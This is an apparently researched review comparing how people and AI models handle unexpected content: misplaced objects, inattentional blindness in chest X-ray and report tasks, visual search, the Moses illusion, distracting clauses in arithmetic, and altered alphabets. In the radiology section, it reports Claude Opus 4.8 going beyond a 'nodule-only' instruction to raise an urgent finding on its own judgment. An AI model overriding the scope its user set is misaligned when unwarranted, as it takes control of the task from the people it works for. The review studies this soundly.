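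The answer changes if the original photographs are the baseline. Compared with those, people lost 30 to 50 points in unsuitable scenes and CRTNet lost 27 to 40, with people losing more at three of the four sizes. This is because pasting lowered people's scores by 13 to 37 points even when the new scene suited the object, whereas it never lowered CRTNet's by more than about 6. *When Pigs Fly* suggests wrong relative sizes, unnatural edges and the loss of clues specific to the original photograph as possible reasons.

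The pasted pictures are the better baseline, because measuring from the originals blames the unsuitable scenes for damage that the pasting did.

On the same pictures, moving objects to an unsuitable scene lowered CATNet's accuracy by 26 to 47 points but Faster R-CNN's by only 5 to 14. DenseNet, which received little more than the cropped object, never lost more than 7. This lack of context hurt DenseNet on the smallest objects in their original photographs, where the surroundings are most useful. It was right 13% of the time on these, compared with 56% for people. How much an unsuitable scene hurts a model therefore depends largely on how much of the scene its designers let it use, so these results don't support a general claim that models are hurt more than people, or less.

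People and CRTNet shared one failure, naming objects less accurately in an unsuitable scene than with no scene at all. For objects spanning about four degrees of visual angle, people's accuracy fell from 62% without a scene to 39% in an unsuitable one, and CRTNet's fell from 77% to 51%.

The people who shared this failure saw each image only briefly. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the exposure from 50 to 100 or 200 milliseconds barely affected people's accuracy, but even 200 milliseconds is too short for a second look. The researchers tried to give CATNet a matching time limit by treating each of its processing steps as 25 milliseconds. This conversion is a convention, and a different one would have been just as defensible.

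They also found that when a mask followed a picture shown for 50 or 100 milliseconds, the surroundings helped people less, though the mask did not hurt their performance when the object appeared alone. People may therefore seem less dependent on context in a study with masks than in one without.

### Floating, misplaced and enlarged objects in rendered rooms

The main experiment in *When Pigs Fly* used 15,773 rendered pictures of rooms in seven virtual apartments. The researchers lifted some objects a quarter of a metre into the air, put others in unlikely places, such as a microwave in a bathroom, and enlarged others to two, three or four times their normal size. Some pictures combined two violations, showing objects floating in front of walls, windows and doorways in rooms where those objects rarely occur. The experiment also included normal pictures and pictures with everything except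 the object blanked out or replaced by noise.

As before, people saw a box, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed a word. About 400 people took part in each experiment, for a total of about 67,000 trials. The models had been trained on photographs, so they could be scored only on the 16 kinds of object that appeared in both those photographs and the virtual apartments.

| Change to the object | People | CRTNet |
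|---|---|---|
| Floating | Less accurate, and for small objects slightly worse than with no scene | Less accurate, and for small objects worse than with no scene |
| In an unlikely place | Less accurate | Less accurate, and for small objects worse than with no scene |
| Too large for the room | Less accurate, although larger objects are otherwise easier | Less accurate, and for small objects worse than with no scene |
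| Floating and in an unlikely place | Much less accurate, and for small objects far worse than with no scene | Less accurate, and for small objects worse than with no scene |

The row for size is relevant to the giant toothbrush result. People again did worse with objects that were too large, even though they had seen a box marking exactly where to look, but this time a network did worse too. "Humans, but not deep neural networks" is therefore too broad a description of who has trouble with giant objects. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. The students had to find a named target, while CRTNet had to name a marked one.

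Because people have more experience than the models, the comparison rests mainly on whether the same changes lowered accuracy for both. Across 12 combinations of scene and object size, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.66 for DenseNet and 0.36 for CATNet.

A high correlation here is weaker evidence of human-like use of context than it seems. Half of the 12 combinations had small objects and half had large ones, so any model that, like people, does better on large objects will tend to correlate with them. A version of CRTNet that answered from the object alone had the same correlation as the full model, 0.89. Combining the object with the rest of the room therefore can't have contributed much to the similarity between CRTNet's pattern of scores and people's.

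### How much a suitable scene helps

An observer who uses the scene to recognise objects should do better when the scene fits the object and worse when it doesn't. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026), in *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*, studied the improvement from a fitting scene. They placed 3D objects in indoor scenes and compared these images with versions in which the scene was scrambled, which kept its general mix of coarse and fine detail but removed any recognisable layout.

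According to the study's 2025 preprint, *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?*, people recognised objects better in the intact scenes. The advantage was greatest when the object was partly hidden, crowded by other objects, or seen from an unusual angle. Conventional networks trained only on images did not show this advantage. Vision-language models such as CLIP came close to human accuracy and resembled people most when they answered by matching the picture to words.

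The conventional networks failed here in an unusual way, by not benefiting from something helpful. Zhang and colleagues had noticed something similar in DeepLab, which nearly matched CATNet on large objects but benefited from the surroundings much less than people did.

Rajaei and colleagues compared intact scenes with scrambled ones, so their result concerns objects that fit their scenes. A bathroom with a toaster in it suggests wrong answers, which a scrambled kitchen doesn't. Models that gain most from a suitable scene might also lose most in an unsuitable one, as CATNet and CRTNet did compared with DenseNet. If so, vision-language models that use context as people do should also make more human-like errors on misplaced objects. The study's result makes that prediction plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

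Training with language may also help models recognise partly covered objects. Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) covered parts of natural photographs and had people and networks categorise them quickly. Vision-language models did better than people on the most heavily covered pictures, and their mistakes were similar in meaning to people's. Most networks trained only on images became much less accurate.

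Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the advantage that people get from a lifetime of looking at rooms. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, they replaced household objects in virtual scenes with invented ones. People watched 40 short clips of these objects, for example one that always appeared where a toothbrush would be. They then watched 40 clips in which a black box hid the object, and had to identify it from its surroundings.

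The 160 people did better than chance but made many errors, even though they could look for as long as they liked. Those who were given names for the objects during training did only slightly better than those who were not. Several networks did better than the people, including one the researchers designed for the task, although none of the networks had trained on these scenes.

The invented objects removed one advantage that people had, but people still knew what bathrooms look like, and the networks had been trained on other pictures. The task also rewards guessing from context, because the object was invisible. Guessing from context would give the wrong answer for an elephant in a living room, so a high score on this task doesn't indicate that a network would handle that image well.

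### Which objects people and models rely on

People and vision-language models can also differ in what they mention when describing a scene. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception through Counterfactual Semantic Saliency*, measured this by removing one object at a time from ordinary photographs and checking how much the descriptions changed.

The researchers started with 307 photographs and used an image generator to make 1,306 versions, each with one object missing. They asked 227 people and 19 models for one sentence about what might be happening in each picture. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, since someone who had seen the original would have remembered the missing object. After removing poor answers, the researchers had 16,289 human descriptions, or about ten per picture. Each model described each picture five times.

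A program turned every description into a list of numbers $e$, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists. The importance of an object $o$ is then

$$\mathrm{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(e_j, e'_k)$$

where $e_j$ comes from a description of the original and $e'_k$ from a description of the version without the object. If the descriptions hardly change, the score is close to zero. The object with the highest score is the one that matters most to the description.

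In one photograph, a fishing rod mattered most to how people understood the scene. When it was missing, they described the remaining equipment as trash. Models often still inferred that someone was fishing, or mentioned the rod as though it were there. A large white bird affected the models' descriptions more than the rod did.

Two groups of about five people agreed on the most important object in 73% of the photographs. The models agreed with people in 57% to 65% of them. Compared with people, models depended more on objects that were large, central or high in contrast, and less on human figures. Of these four differences, only the one for size reliably predicted which models agreed least with people.

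Wen and colleagues matched more conditions than most of the other studies, including the wording of the request. But their human figure of 73% compares the averages of two groups, whereas each model's answers come from that model alone. A single person might agree with the group less than 73% of the time, and perhaps no more than the models do. We can't tell from this study, because nobody saw both the original and a version with an object missing.

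None of the photographs had an object added to make it odd, so the study doesn't measure failure on unexpected inputs. It does suggest that a model that depends heavily on size would probably mention an elephant that fills half a living room but might leave out a trombone in the corner. Testing this would also require a different request, because both people and models were told to avoid objects that don't help to explain the scene. Someone following that instruction could see the trombone and still leave it out.

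In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) also found that models' descriptions could be good but reflect different priorities from people's. They tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film frames of complicated social situations. On the film frames, the four older models did worse than the poorest human descriptions, while the five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best. The newer models also did well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so memory of the films doesn't explain their success.

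The newer models rarely missed, misnamed or invented an object. Their one remaining difference from people was that they sometimes relied on different parts of the picture. To measure this, Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of the picture at a time and compared which covered third changed the description most. That gives only three values per picture, and a correlation over three values can vary widely by chance. Some of the pictures that the researchers count as showing a difference may therefore show only noise.

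Those models are at least a year old, and the detectors and classifiers in the earlier studies are much older. *GestaltBench* (2026), published in November, tests people and newer models on recognising a whole figure from its scattered parts. Two people scored 66.7% on 60 items. On the same items, with the same questions and scoring, GPT-5.5 scored 18.3%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0%. More specific prompts helped the models detect the figures, but the models still often failed to recognise them on the hardest tasks.

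The gap is large, but the comparison includes only two people. The gap also varied by task: on one type of item in the wider test, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%, while on another the best model scored 18% and people scored 89%. Finding hidden figures is also different from spotting misplaced objects, and a model that can't assemble a figure from fragments may easily recognize a trombone in plain view. Still, given this result, we can't assume that the newest models see everything people see.

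### What each study matched

| Study | Same for people and models | Different | Who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckstein and colleagues, giant targets | Name of the target, some of the pictures | One second of viewing for people only, 31 pictures that only the detectors saw, hits against probabilities | People missed giant targets. A detector accepted giant lookalikes, in pictures chosen for that error |
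| Bayat and colleagues, odd household scenes | Photographs | People judged whether something was odd, and networks named objects and scenes | Networks made more errors in odd scenes. Nobody tested people's naming |
| Zhang and colleagues, pasted objects | Photographs, location of the object | 200 milliseconds and typed words for people, 55 categories for models | Both did worse in unsuitable scenes |
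| *When Pigs Fly*, rendered rooms | Type of picture, location of the object | 200 milliseconds and typed words for people, a fixed list for models, past experience | Both did worse when objects floated, were misplaced or were too large |
| Rajaei and colleagues, intact and scrambled scenes | Type of scene | Only some models could match pictures to words | Conventional networks failed to gain from an intact scene. People and vision-language models gained |
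| Wen and colleagues, missing objects | Photographs, wording of the request | Answers from ten different people, repeated answers from one model | Neither side had a right answer to miss. Models relied more on large objects |

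## Testing models for inattentional blindness

The studies of out-of-context objects asked people and models to find, name or describe what was in a picture. A test for inattentional blindness has to give them a different task. Kwan Soo Shin did this with models in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, using radiology texts as well as the chest images with an added star or disc.

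### Reports that leave out an emergency

Each of the 64 texts described a lung nodule and a second, more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When four models were free to report all significant findings, they mentioned the urgent one nearly every time. They mentioned the urgent finding in 8% to 53% of cases when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, and never when told to report only the nodule.

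Shin made 48 images by placing a small translucent disc or yellow star on the left or right of 12 pictures. The models either counted pairs of ribs or described everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

| Model | Urgent finding reported in nodule work-up | Star reported while counting ribs | Star reported when describing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
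| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |

Shin calls the difference between the two instructions the inattentional gap. For one text or image, it is

$$G = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{task}}$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model reports the finding or object and 0 if it doesn't. The model's overall gap is the average of $G$ over the items it reported under the open instruction, so a star that the model can't report at all doesn't count against it.

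This rule could create a gap by chance. A model that mentioned the star in a random 80% of its replies, whatever the instruction, would have a gap of 0.2. But on some X-rays, such a model would mention the star when asked to count ribs and omit it when asked to describe everything. None of the four models did this on any X-ray, so chance doesn't explain these gaps.

Two language models judged the replies and agreed closely, with a κ of 0.895 for the texts and 0.918 for the images. However, both read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so they would miss anything after that. When Shin later reran the nodule task and had them judge the full replies, the two OpenAI models mentioned the urgent finding in about 20% of the texts, up from 8% and 9%. The models may have changed in the three weeks between the runs, but the gap remained large.

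Shin also checked the images after the experiment and found that two scenes appeared twice and two pictures weren't X-rays. One was an anatomical drawing and the other was a photograph of X-ray equipment. That left eight different X-rays. On these, GPT-4o still reported the star in none of the counting replies and 94% of the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the disc in 81% of the counting replies and 100% of the descriptions, a difference of three images that could easily be due to chance.

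As a control, the models received 11 of the pictures without an added object. No model reported an object in these pictures while counting ribs. When describing everything, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of them, so its 96% rate for the star partly reflects a tendency to report artificial objects even when none is there. Its d′ was still 1.38, and the other models' ranged from 1.74 to 2.32.

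### Blindness or obedience

A model that counts the ribs and doesn't mention the star may just have answered the question. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. In a clinical example, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. On this view, a prompt gives a model an attentional set just as a counting task gives one to a person.

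People in inattentional blindness experiments also have to answer questions after the task. Simons and Chabris counted observers as having missed the gorilla only if they said no when asked about it. Shin never asked the models such a question. If experimenters scored people only on their answers to the task, as Shin scored the models, nearly everyone who watched the gorilla film would count as having missed it, because the task was to write down a number.

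In a separate run from the rib-counting task, the models were instructed to describe everything. Like a full-attention trial, that run shows that a model can report the star, but not whether it also registered the star while counting ribs.

Shin didn't test people, so nobody knows how many would mention the star if told only to count ribs. The paper reports the models' omission rates for the star, 46% to 100%, alongside the rates at which ordinary observers and radiologists missed a gorilla. These rates aren't comparable, because the models only failed to mention the star, whereas the people, when asked, said they hadn't noticed the gorilla.

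Some of Shin's other results fit obedience better than blindness. In 24 of the texts, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, the replies averaged 189 characters and hardly ever included the urgent finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 included the finding 88% of the time. The extra questions apparently helped this model because a longer reply had room for the finding, whereas extra work made people less likely to notice the gorilla. The OpenAI models left the finding out regardless of the number of questions.

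Shin also tested three stronger models on these texts. GPT-5 never mentioned the urgent finding under either narrow instruction, but many of its replies were empty because it had reached its reasoning limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, and in one reply called it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". That model had evidently detected the finding and recognized the restriction. The other models may also have detected the finding but left it out because of the restriction.

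If the claim is about whether a model can do a job, it makes little difference why its report leaves out a collapsed lung. Shin found that a second model, instructed to check each report against the original text for omissions, restored the urgent finding in all 24 cases. It also raised a false alert on three of 24 texts that had no urgent finding. A hospital could use this check without knowing whether the first model missed the finding or left it out because of its instructions.

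### Finding a target among other items

Visual search experiments test how well an observer finds a known target as the number of other items grows. People find a red digit among blue ones about equally fast no matter how many blue ones there are, an effect called pop-out. Finding a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s takes longer with each added digit, because only the combination of colour and shape identifies the target.

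Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave such displays to three models and 90 people. The models had to identify which quarter of the picture contained the target. The people saw each display briefly (for 1.5 seconds, for example) so that the researchers could compare accuracy instead of speed. When colour alone distinguished the target, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of other digits rose to 99. When it had to use shape, or shape and colour together, its accuracy fell as the display held more items.

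GPT-4o also resembled people in a search for a shaded ball lit from the opposite direction to the rest. Both were better at finding balls lit from below. GPT-4o found 73% of these, compared with 55% of those lit from above. The other two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, were less accurate and less like people. Some of the limits came from lack of practice, since training GPT-4o on 100 examples of a shape search improved it substantially, even on displays more crowded than those it was trained on.

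Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the length of newer models' written reasoning as a stand-in for reaction time. When a red T was the only red letter, GPT-5.5 wrote about the same amount however many letters there were. When it had to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts, it wrote about five more tokens (short pieces of text) for each added letter. People took 9 milliseconds longer per added letter, according to data from 75,910 trials in an earlier study.

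People took even longer when there was no red T, 26 milliseconds per letter, because they had to check more of the display before saying so. GPT-5.5 instead added fewer tokens per letter when the target was absent, only about three. Wick treats this as a difference in how models and people search. But the reversal didn't hold for the same model in a similar task, with a black T among black Ls. There, GPT-5.5 added 12.5 tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, so absence added more, as it did for people.

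The measure also fails for models that write very little reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens per display in the second task and was right every time. It again wrote almost nothing when it had to say whether a tilted bar was present among vertical ones, but it was right on only 51 of 100 displays without a tilted bar. Short reasoning can accompany either an easy search or a careless one, so researchers have to report accuracy along with reasoning length.

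None of these results measures inattentional blindness, because the observer knows what to look for. Some people missed a red cross while tracking black or white letters, but it would have popped out if they had been searching for it. Similarly, a model that finds a red digit among 99 others might fail to mention a red star when asked to count ribs.

### A computational account of human misses

In *The gorilla in the machine*, Belledonne and Yildirim (2026) propose that people miss things because the visual system saves effort by changing how it represents a scene. They call this the perceptual reframing hypothesis. Their program represents objects that matter to the task individually and merges the rest into groups, each with only a rough position, motion and shade. It revises this division every few hundred milliseconds.

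*It's a feature, not a bug* (Belledonne and Yildirim, 2025) describes an earlier version, which simulated the task of counting how often light shapes bounce off the walls while dark shapes move among them. If an extra dark shape drifts through, the program attributes the new signal to a loose group of dark things it already has in that area, so it doesn't create a separate object. An extra light shape fits none of the light objects the program is tracking, so the program creates a new one. The researchers counted the program as aware of the extra shape if it tracked the shape as a separate object, with over 50% confidence, for at least six frames.

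By this criterion, the program almost always noticed a light shape and almost never a dark one, much like people. Two simplified versions that represented every object separately noticed nearly all the extra shapes but made more counting errors. In this account, missing the gorilla results from using limited resources to count well.

The 2025 paper calls this the first model of human inattentional blindness, but *Inattentional Blindness in Visual Search*, by Chapman-Rounds, Lucas and Keller, also presents a model that shows the effect. The 2026 conference abstract reports that the program predicts people's responses on individual trials and that an experiment confirmed a new effect the program had predicted, but the abstract gives no figures.

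The theory was developed to describe people, but it suggests a way to test vision-language models. It predicts that misses depend on how closely the unexpected object resembles the things the observer is ignoring. If a model leaves out the object only because nobody asked about it, this resemblance should matter much less.

### A gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) hid a gorilla in a data set. They gave students made-up data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. Plotting one variable against the other produces a picture of a waving gorilla. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in average daily steps, and then say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded.

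Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed the gorilla, as did 5 of the 14 without. The difference is large, but the groups were small. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalyzed the results and found them about six times as likely if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla as if they make no difference, which it called modest evidence. The students could also test the hypotheses without plotting the data, and many of them missed the gorilla because they never made the picture rather than because they overlooked it.

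*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes giving the same data, with only the open question, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both made scatterplots and then discussed averages and correlations. Neither recognised a gorilla, even when given the plot as an image, though GPT-4o mentioned an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that the data looked artificial. They had no hypotheses to distract them and still failed with the image in view, so this looks like a failure to recognise the shape. However, the evidence is only one conversation with each model, and both models are old.

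Expectations can also mislead models when they read plots. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly reversed the horsepower figures in a well-known data set about cars, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plotted the data and described the usual relationship, the opposite of what the plot showed. Couch and Altman expect data scientists to do better but didn't test any. Posit, the software company that published the test on its blog, reports that models read plots fairly accurately when the content doesn't conflict with their expectations.

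A better starting point for a matched test is *Jurassic Mark* by Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021). People saw series of seven scatterplots and judged which way the blue crosses sloped more often. In two of the plots, a set of green circles formed a dinosaur. When each plot stayed on screen for one second, 14 of 15 people missed the dinosaur, and at 2.5 seconds 11 of 18 did. Among people who only looked for anything unusual, 5 of 20 missed it at one second and 2 of 19 at 2.5 seconds.

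Boger and colleagues also asked about a gorilla that never appeared. The one person who reported the dinosaur after one-second displays also reported the gorilla, so perhaps nobody in that group saw the dinosaur.

### A matched gorilla test

These scatterplots are still images, so people and models can both take the test. The surprise question is harder to make fair, because a person answers it from memory after the picture has gone, while a chat model still has the picture in the conversation and can use it again. If the experimenter deletes the picture and leaves only the text, the model has no record of anything it didn't write down, so a "no" isn't evidence that it missed something in the picture.

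If a model's weights are public, the experimenter can block its access to the picture before asking about the unexpected object, but keep the internal states the model computed while writing its earlier answer. Those states can carry information from the picture. They resemble a person's memory only loosely, so the test needs a control to check that it works.

1. **Make the plots.** Each critical plot hides one of four shapes, such as a kangaroo, a teapot, an umbrella or a bicycle. Gorillas and dinosaurs are too well known from earlier studies. The shape consists of green circles in half the critical plots, and of circles in the same blue as the crosses in the other half.

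2. **Give everyone the same task.** People and the model read the same instruction and then judge which way the blue crosses slope in a few ordinary plots and one last plot. People see each plot for 2.5 seconds, which has no equivalent for the model. Both have to do well on the crosses, or there is no evidence that they were doing the task.

3. **Allow only a one-word answer.** Everyone answers "forward" or "backward", and the model writes no reasoning. Nobody can mention the shape at this stage, so leaving it out doesn't count as a miss.

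4. **Remove the picture and ask.** The questions are whether anything besides the crosses stood out, whether any of the points formed a shape, and which of the four shapes it was. Everyone has to choose a shape, even after saying no, because people who deny noticing something can still guess better than chance.

5. **Run the controls.** A second group gets the same plots with the instruction to look for anything unusual and answer "done". In both groups, half the participants get a last plot without a shape, which gives the rate of false alarms. The experimenter also asks the model the same questions with the picture still available, and shows people the last plot again.

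The test needs 600 people, 150 in each of the four combinations. The model gets 150 different plots per combination, each in a new session.

The explanations for a model's silence predict different answers to the question about a shape:

| Explanation | After judging the crosses, picture blocked | After looking for anything unusual, picture blocked | After judging the crosses, picture available |
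|---|---|---|---|
| It registered the shape but nobody had asked | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| Something like inattentional blindness | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| It can't recognise the shape | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| It retains too little once the picture is blocked | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly yes |

A model that always answers yes would fit the first row, but it would also report shapes in plots that have none. If the last row is right, the test can't show whether the model noticed the shape, and the experimenter needs another way to preserve what the model registered.

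The colour of the circles can also be used to test the second row. People should miss the green shapes more often than the blue ones, because they are ignoring green and looking for blue. If the model does the same, its misses depend on an attentional set, as people's do. If it misses both equally often, it resembles people less.

Even a result in the second row could mean that the model registered the shape but didn't retain it, as can also happen with people. The method in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) could help check for this. It translates a vision-language model's internal states into a ranking of words, so a researcher can check how high "kangaroo" ranks while the model is judging the crosses. Huang and Wang found that objects and colours can be read this way and that the question changes which of them are most accessible.

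Such a reading also needs the plots without a shape as a control, because a word can rank high even when the image doesn't show it. In one of Huang and Wang's examples, a question about a skateboard move put the correct word, "grind", ninth in the model's vocabulary when the image was blank. If "kangaroo" ranks high only when the plot contains one, and the model then says it noticed nothing, the information was there and the model failed to use it. If the word never ranks high during the task but does when the model is looking for anything unusual, the task probably affected the model before it began to answer.

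## Unexpected content in text

With text, people and models can receive exactly the same words, which makes one part of a fair comparison easier. The comparison can still be unfair if one side has had more practice, if the task makes an extra demand that is hard for only one side, or if the model has seen the test before.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson discovered this illusion in 1981. They had warned people that some questions might be flawed, but people who knew the relevant facts still answered 52% of the flawed questions as if nothing were wrong. The illusion requires a wrong name that is close to the right one, and it disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

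Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, ran four experiments with 914 people and ruled out several simpler explanations. Each person answered 40 questions, half of them flawed, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah). The options were the tempting answer ("two"), a plainly wrong one ("three"), "don't know", and a statement that the question can't be answered. Because that last option was always available, people had no reason to say "two" out of politeness. Students still gave the tempting answer to 49% of the flawed questions, and 200 people online did so for 53%.

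The errors weren't due to ignorance either. The online group later answered direct questions, such as who took the animals on the ark, and the rate was still 52% when the researchers counted only the facts each person had known. Money helped a little, as students who could earn up to €12 for correct answers gave the tempting answer 40% of the time, compared with 48% for those paid a flat rate.

People in the online group rejected about 33% of the flawed questions and 2% of the sound ones, the latter being the false alarm rate. These rates give a d′ of roughly 1.5 and a response bias of 1.2, which means people could tell the two kinds apart to some extent but were very reluctant to object.

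*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a similar test of two early chat models, ChatGPT and Vicuna. The instructions gave an example of a flawed question and told the models to answer "wrong" whenever they saw one. Any other answer, including "don't know", counted as falling for the illusion. Under that rule, Speckmann and Unkelbach's students would have failed on 61% of the flawed questions instead of 49%. Human and model failure rates are therefore comparable only if both are scored by the same rule.

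According to *Deflating Deflationism*, early or smaller models often answered "two" to the original question. A newer model that answers "it was Noah" may have detected the error, or its training data may have included discussions of this famous illusion. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) used newly written questions, such as where whales have their gills, and reports in its full title that the biases "disappeared in GPT-4", a 2023 model. To compare people with a 2026 model, an experimenter should write 40 new questions, half of them flawed, and give the people and the model the same four options and the same warning.

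### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

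The researchers made 58,052 variants of 100 problems by adding irrelevant sentences, and tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, on a random sample of 4,000. The models solved every sampled variant of at most 18% of the problems they could solve in their original form. Even an accurate model would score low on this measure, because the sample had about 40 variants of each problem. A model with an independent 96% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 for only about 20% of problems. The 18% therefore shows that irrelevant sentences cause errors, but not how often.

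Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information improved their scores. Some of the errors may therefore have come from assuming that every number in a problem should be used, which is reasonable because school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed. Students make this assumption too. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes shortcuts that students use to turn the words into a calculation. These often work on standard problems but fail on problems where the real situation matters.

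Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses to math problems that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer, and the models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suspected that the models were copying steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. This is a claim about how the models reach their answers, and neither they nor Shi and colleagues tested people on the problems. Shi and colleagues do cite psychologists who found that irrelevant information lowers the accuracy of some children and even adults. If people's accuracy also falls, a fall in a model's accuracy isn't enough to show that the model doesn't reason.

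Adding a misleading clause also makes a problem longer and introduces another number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for both by adding a filler clause that contains the same number but gives no reason to calculate with it. If a model does worse with the misleading clause than with the filler, the difference comes from how it interprets the clause. In a related check, lengthening problems with padding changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

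Small models were still easy to distract in 2026. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models trained to reason before answering lost 14 to 20 points. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) found that five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters coped fairly well when other arithmetic problems surrounded the one they had to solve. But the prompt repeated the question and told the model to answer only that one, which strongly hinted at what to ignore. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than any of these, so the results are a poor guide to how easily irrelevant facts distract the leading models.

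### A second task while reading

Experimenters can give a model a side task, as they do with people. Gupta and colleagues gave models one alongside an arithmetic problem. Counting keywords lowered the models' accuracy on the problem from 88% to 82%, while remembering a sequence of three words made no difference.

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with nearly the same procedure for people and models. Both read a sentence and answered a question about it. In one condition, the sentence contained sums that the reader had to solve. In another, the reader could ignore the sums. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini understood plausible sentences better than implausible ones, and the gap was widest when the models had to solve the sums.

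The condition with sums to ignore makes it less likely that the wider gap came from the clutter in the sentence. The likelier cause is the work of solving the sums, which seems to make these models rely more on what a sentence would normally mean. An experimenter who borrows this design should also check the answers to the sums, because a model that skips them isn't doing the extra work. Most of the models got around 90% right, but Llama 3.3 got less than 80%.

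### Practice and nested sentences

People who had received some practice did better than language models on nested sentences such as "The farmers that the dog near the gates follows are tired", where "follows" agrees with "dog", although "gates" is closer, and "are" agrees with "farmers". When Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples to match that practice, people no longer did better.

Worked examples can explain the task or teach the skill being tested. Explaining the task is fair if people also had an explanation, but teaching the skill would change what the test measures. To separate these effects, an experimenter could use only simple sentences in the examples, then test both people and models on nested ones. If the models still improve, the examples probably helped by making the task clear.

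Another way to remove the difficulty is to measure the probabilities a model gives to sentences instead of asking it about them. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank tested grammar both ways. They asked a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and they also checked which one it gave a higher probability. The probabilities often revealed more knowledge of grammar than the answers did. Comparing probabilities is a good way to find out what a model can do, but it has no human equivalent, so the model has the easier test if people have to judge the sentences and it doesn't.

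### Counting and altered alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l becomes i j k m. The dispute over shuffled alphabets was about such puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, with about the same score on each. The models averaged 35% to 49%, and their scores dropped sharply when the alphabet changed. On the hardest puzzles, people got only 26% right, so the contrast mostly disappeared.

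Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already responded to an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. To check whether GPT-4 was failing at counting positions rather than at analogies, they tested 196 people and GPT-4 on a shuffled alphabet from Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), an earlier criticism. GPT-4 did worse than people when it had to answer directly, but about as well when it could write and run code, which it used to find each letter's position.

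Webb and colleagues tested their explanation for GPT-4's failures the right way, by naming a constraint, removing it and checking that the score recovered. However, they removed two constraints at once. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well. Writing out the reasoning might have been enough to raise the score, even without code.

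One detail does support the counting explanation. GPT-4 had code available for ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a step of two letters, but it got nine wrong. The one it got right was the only one where it used the code to measure the step.

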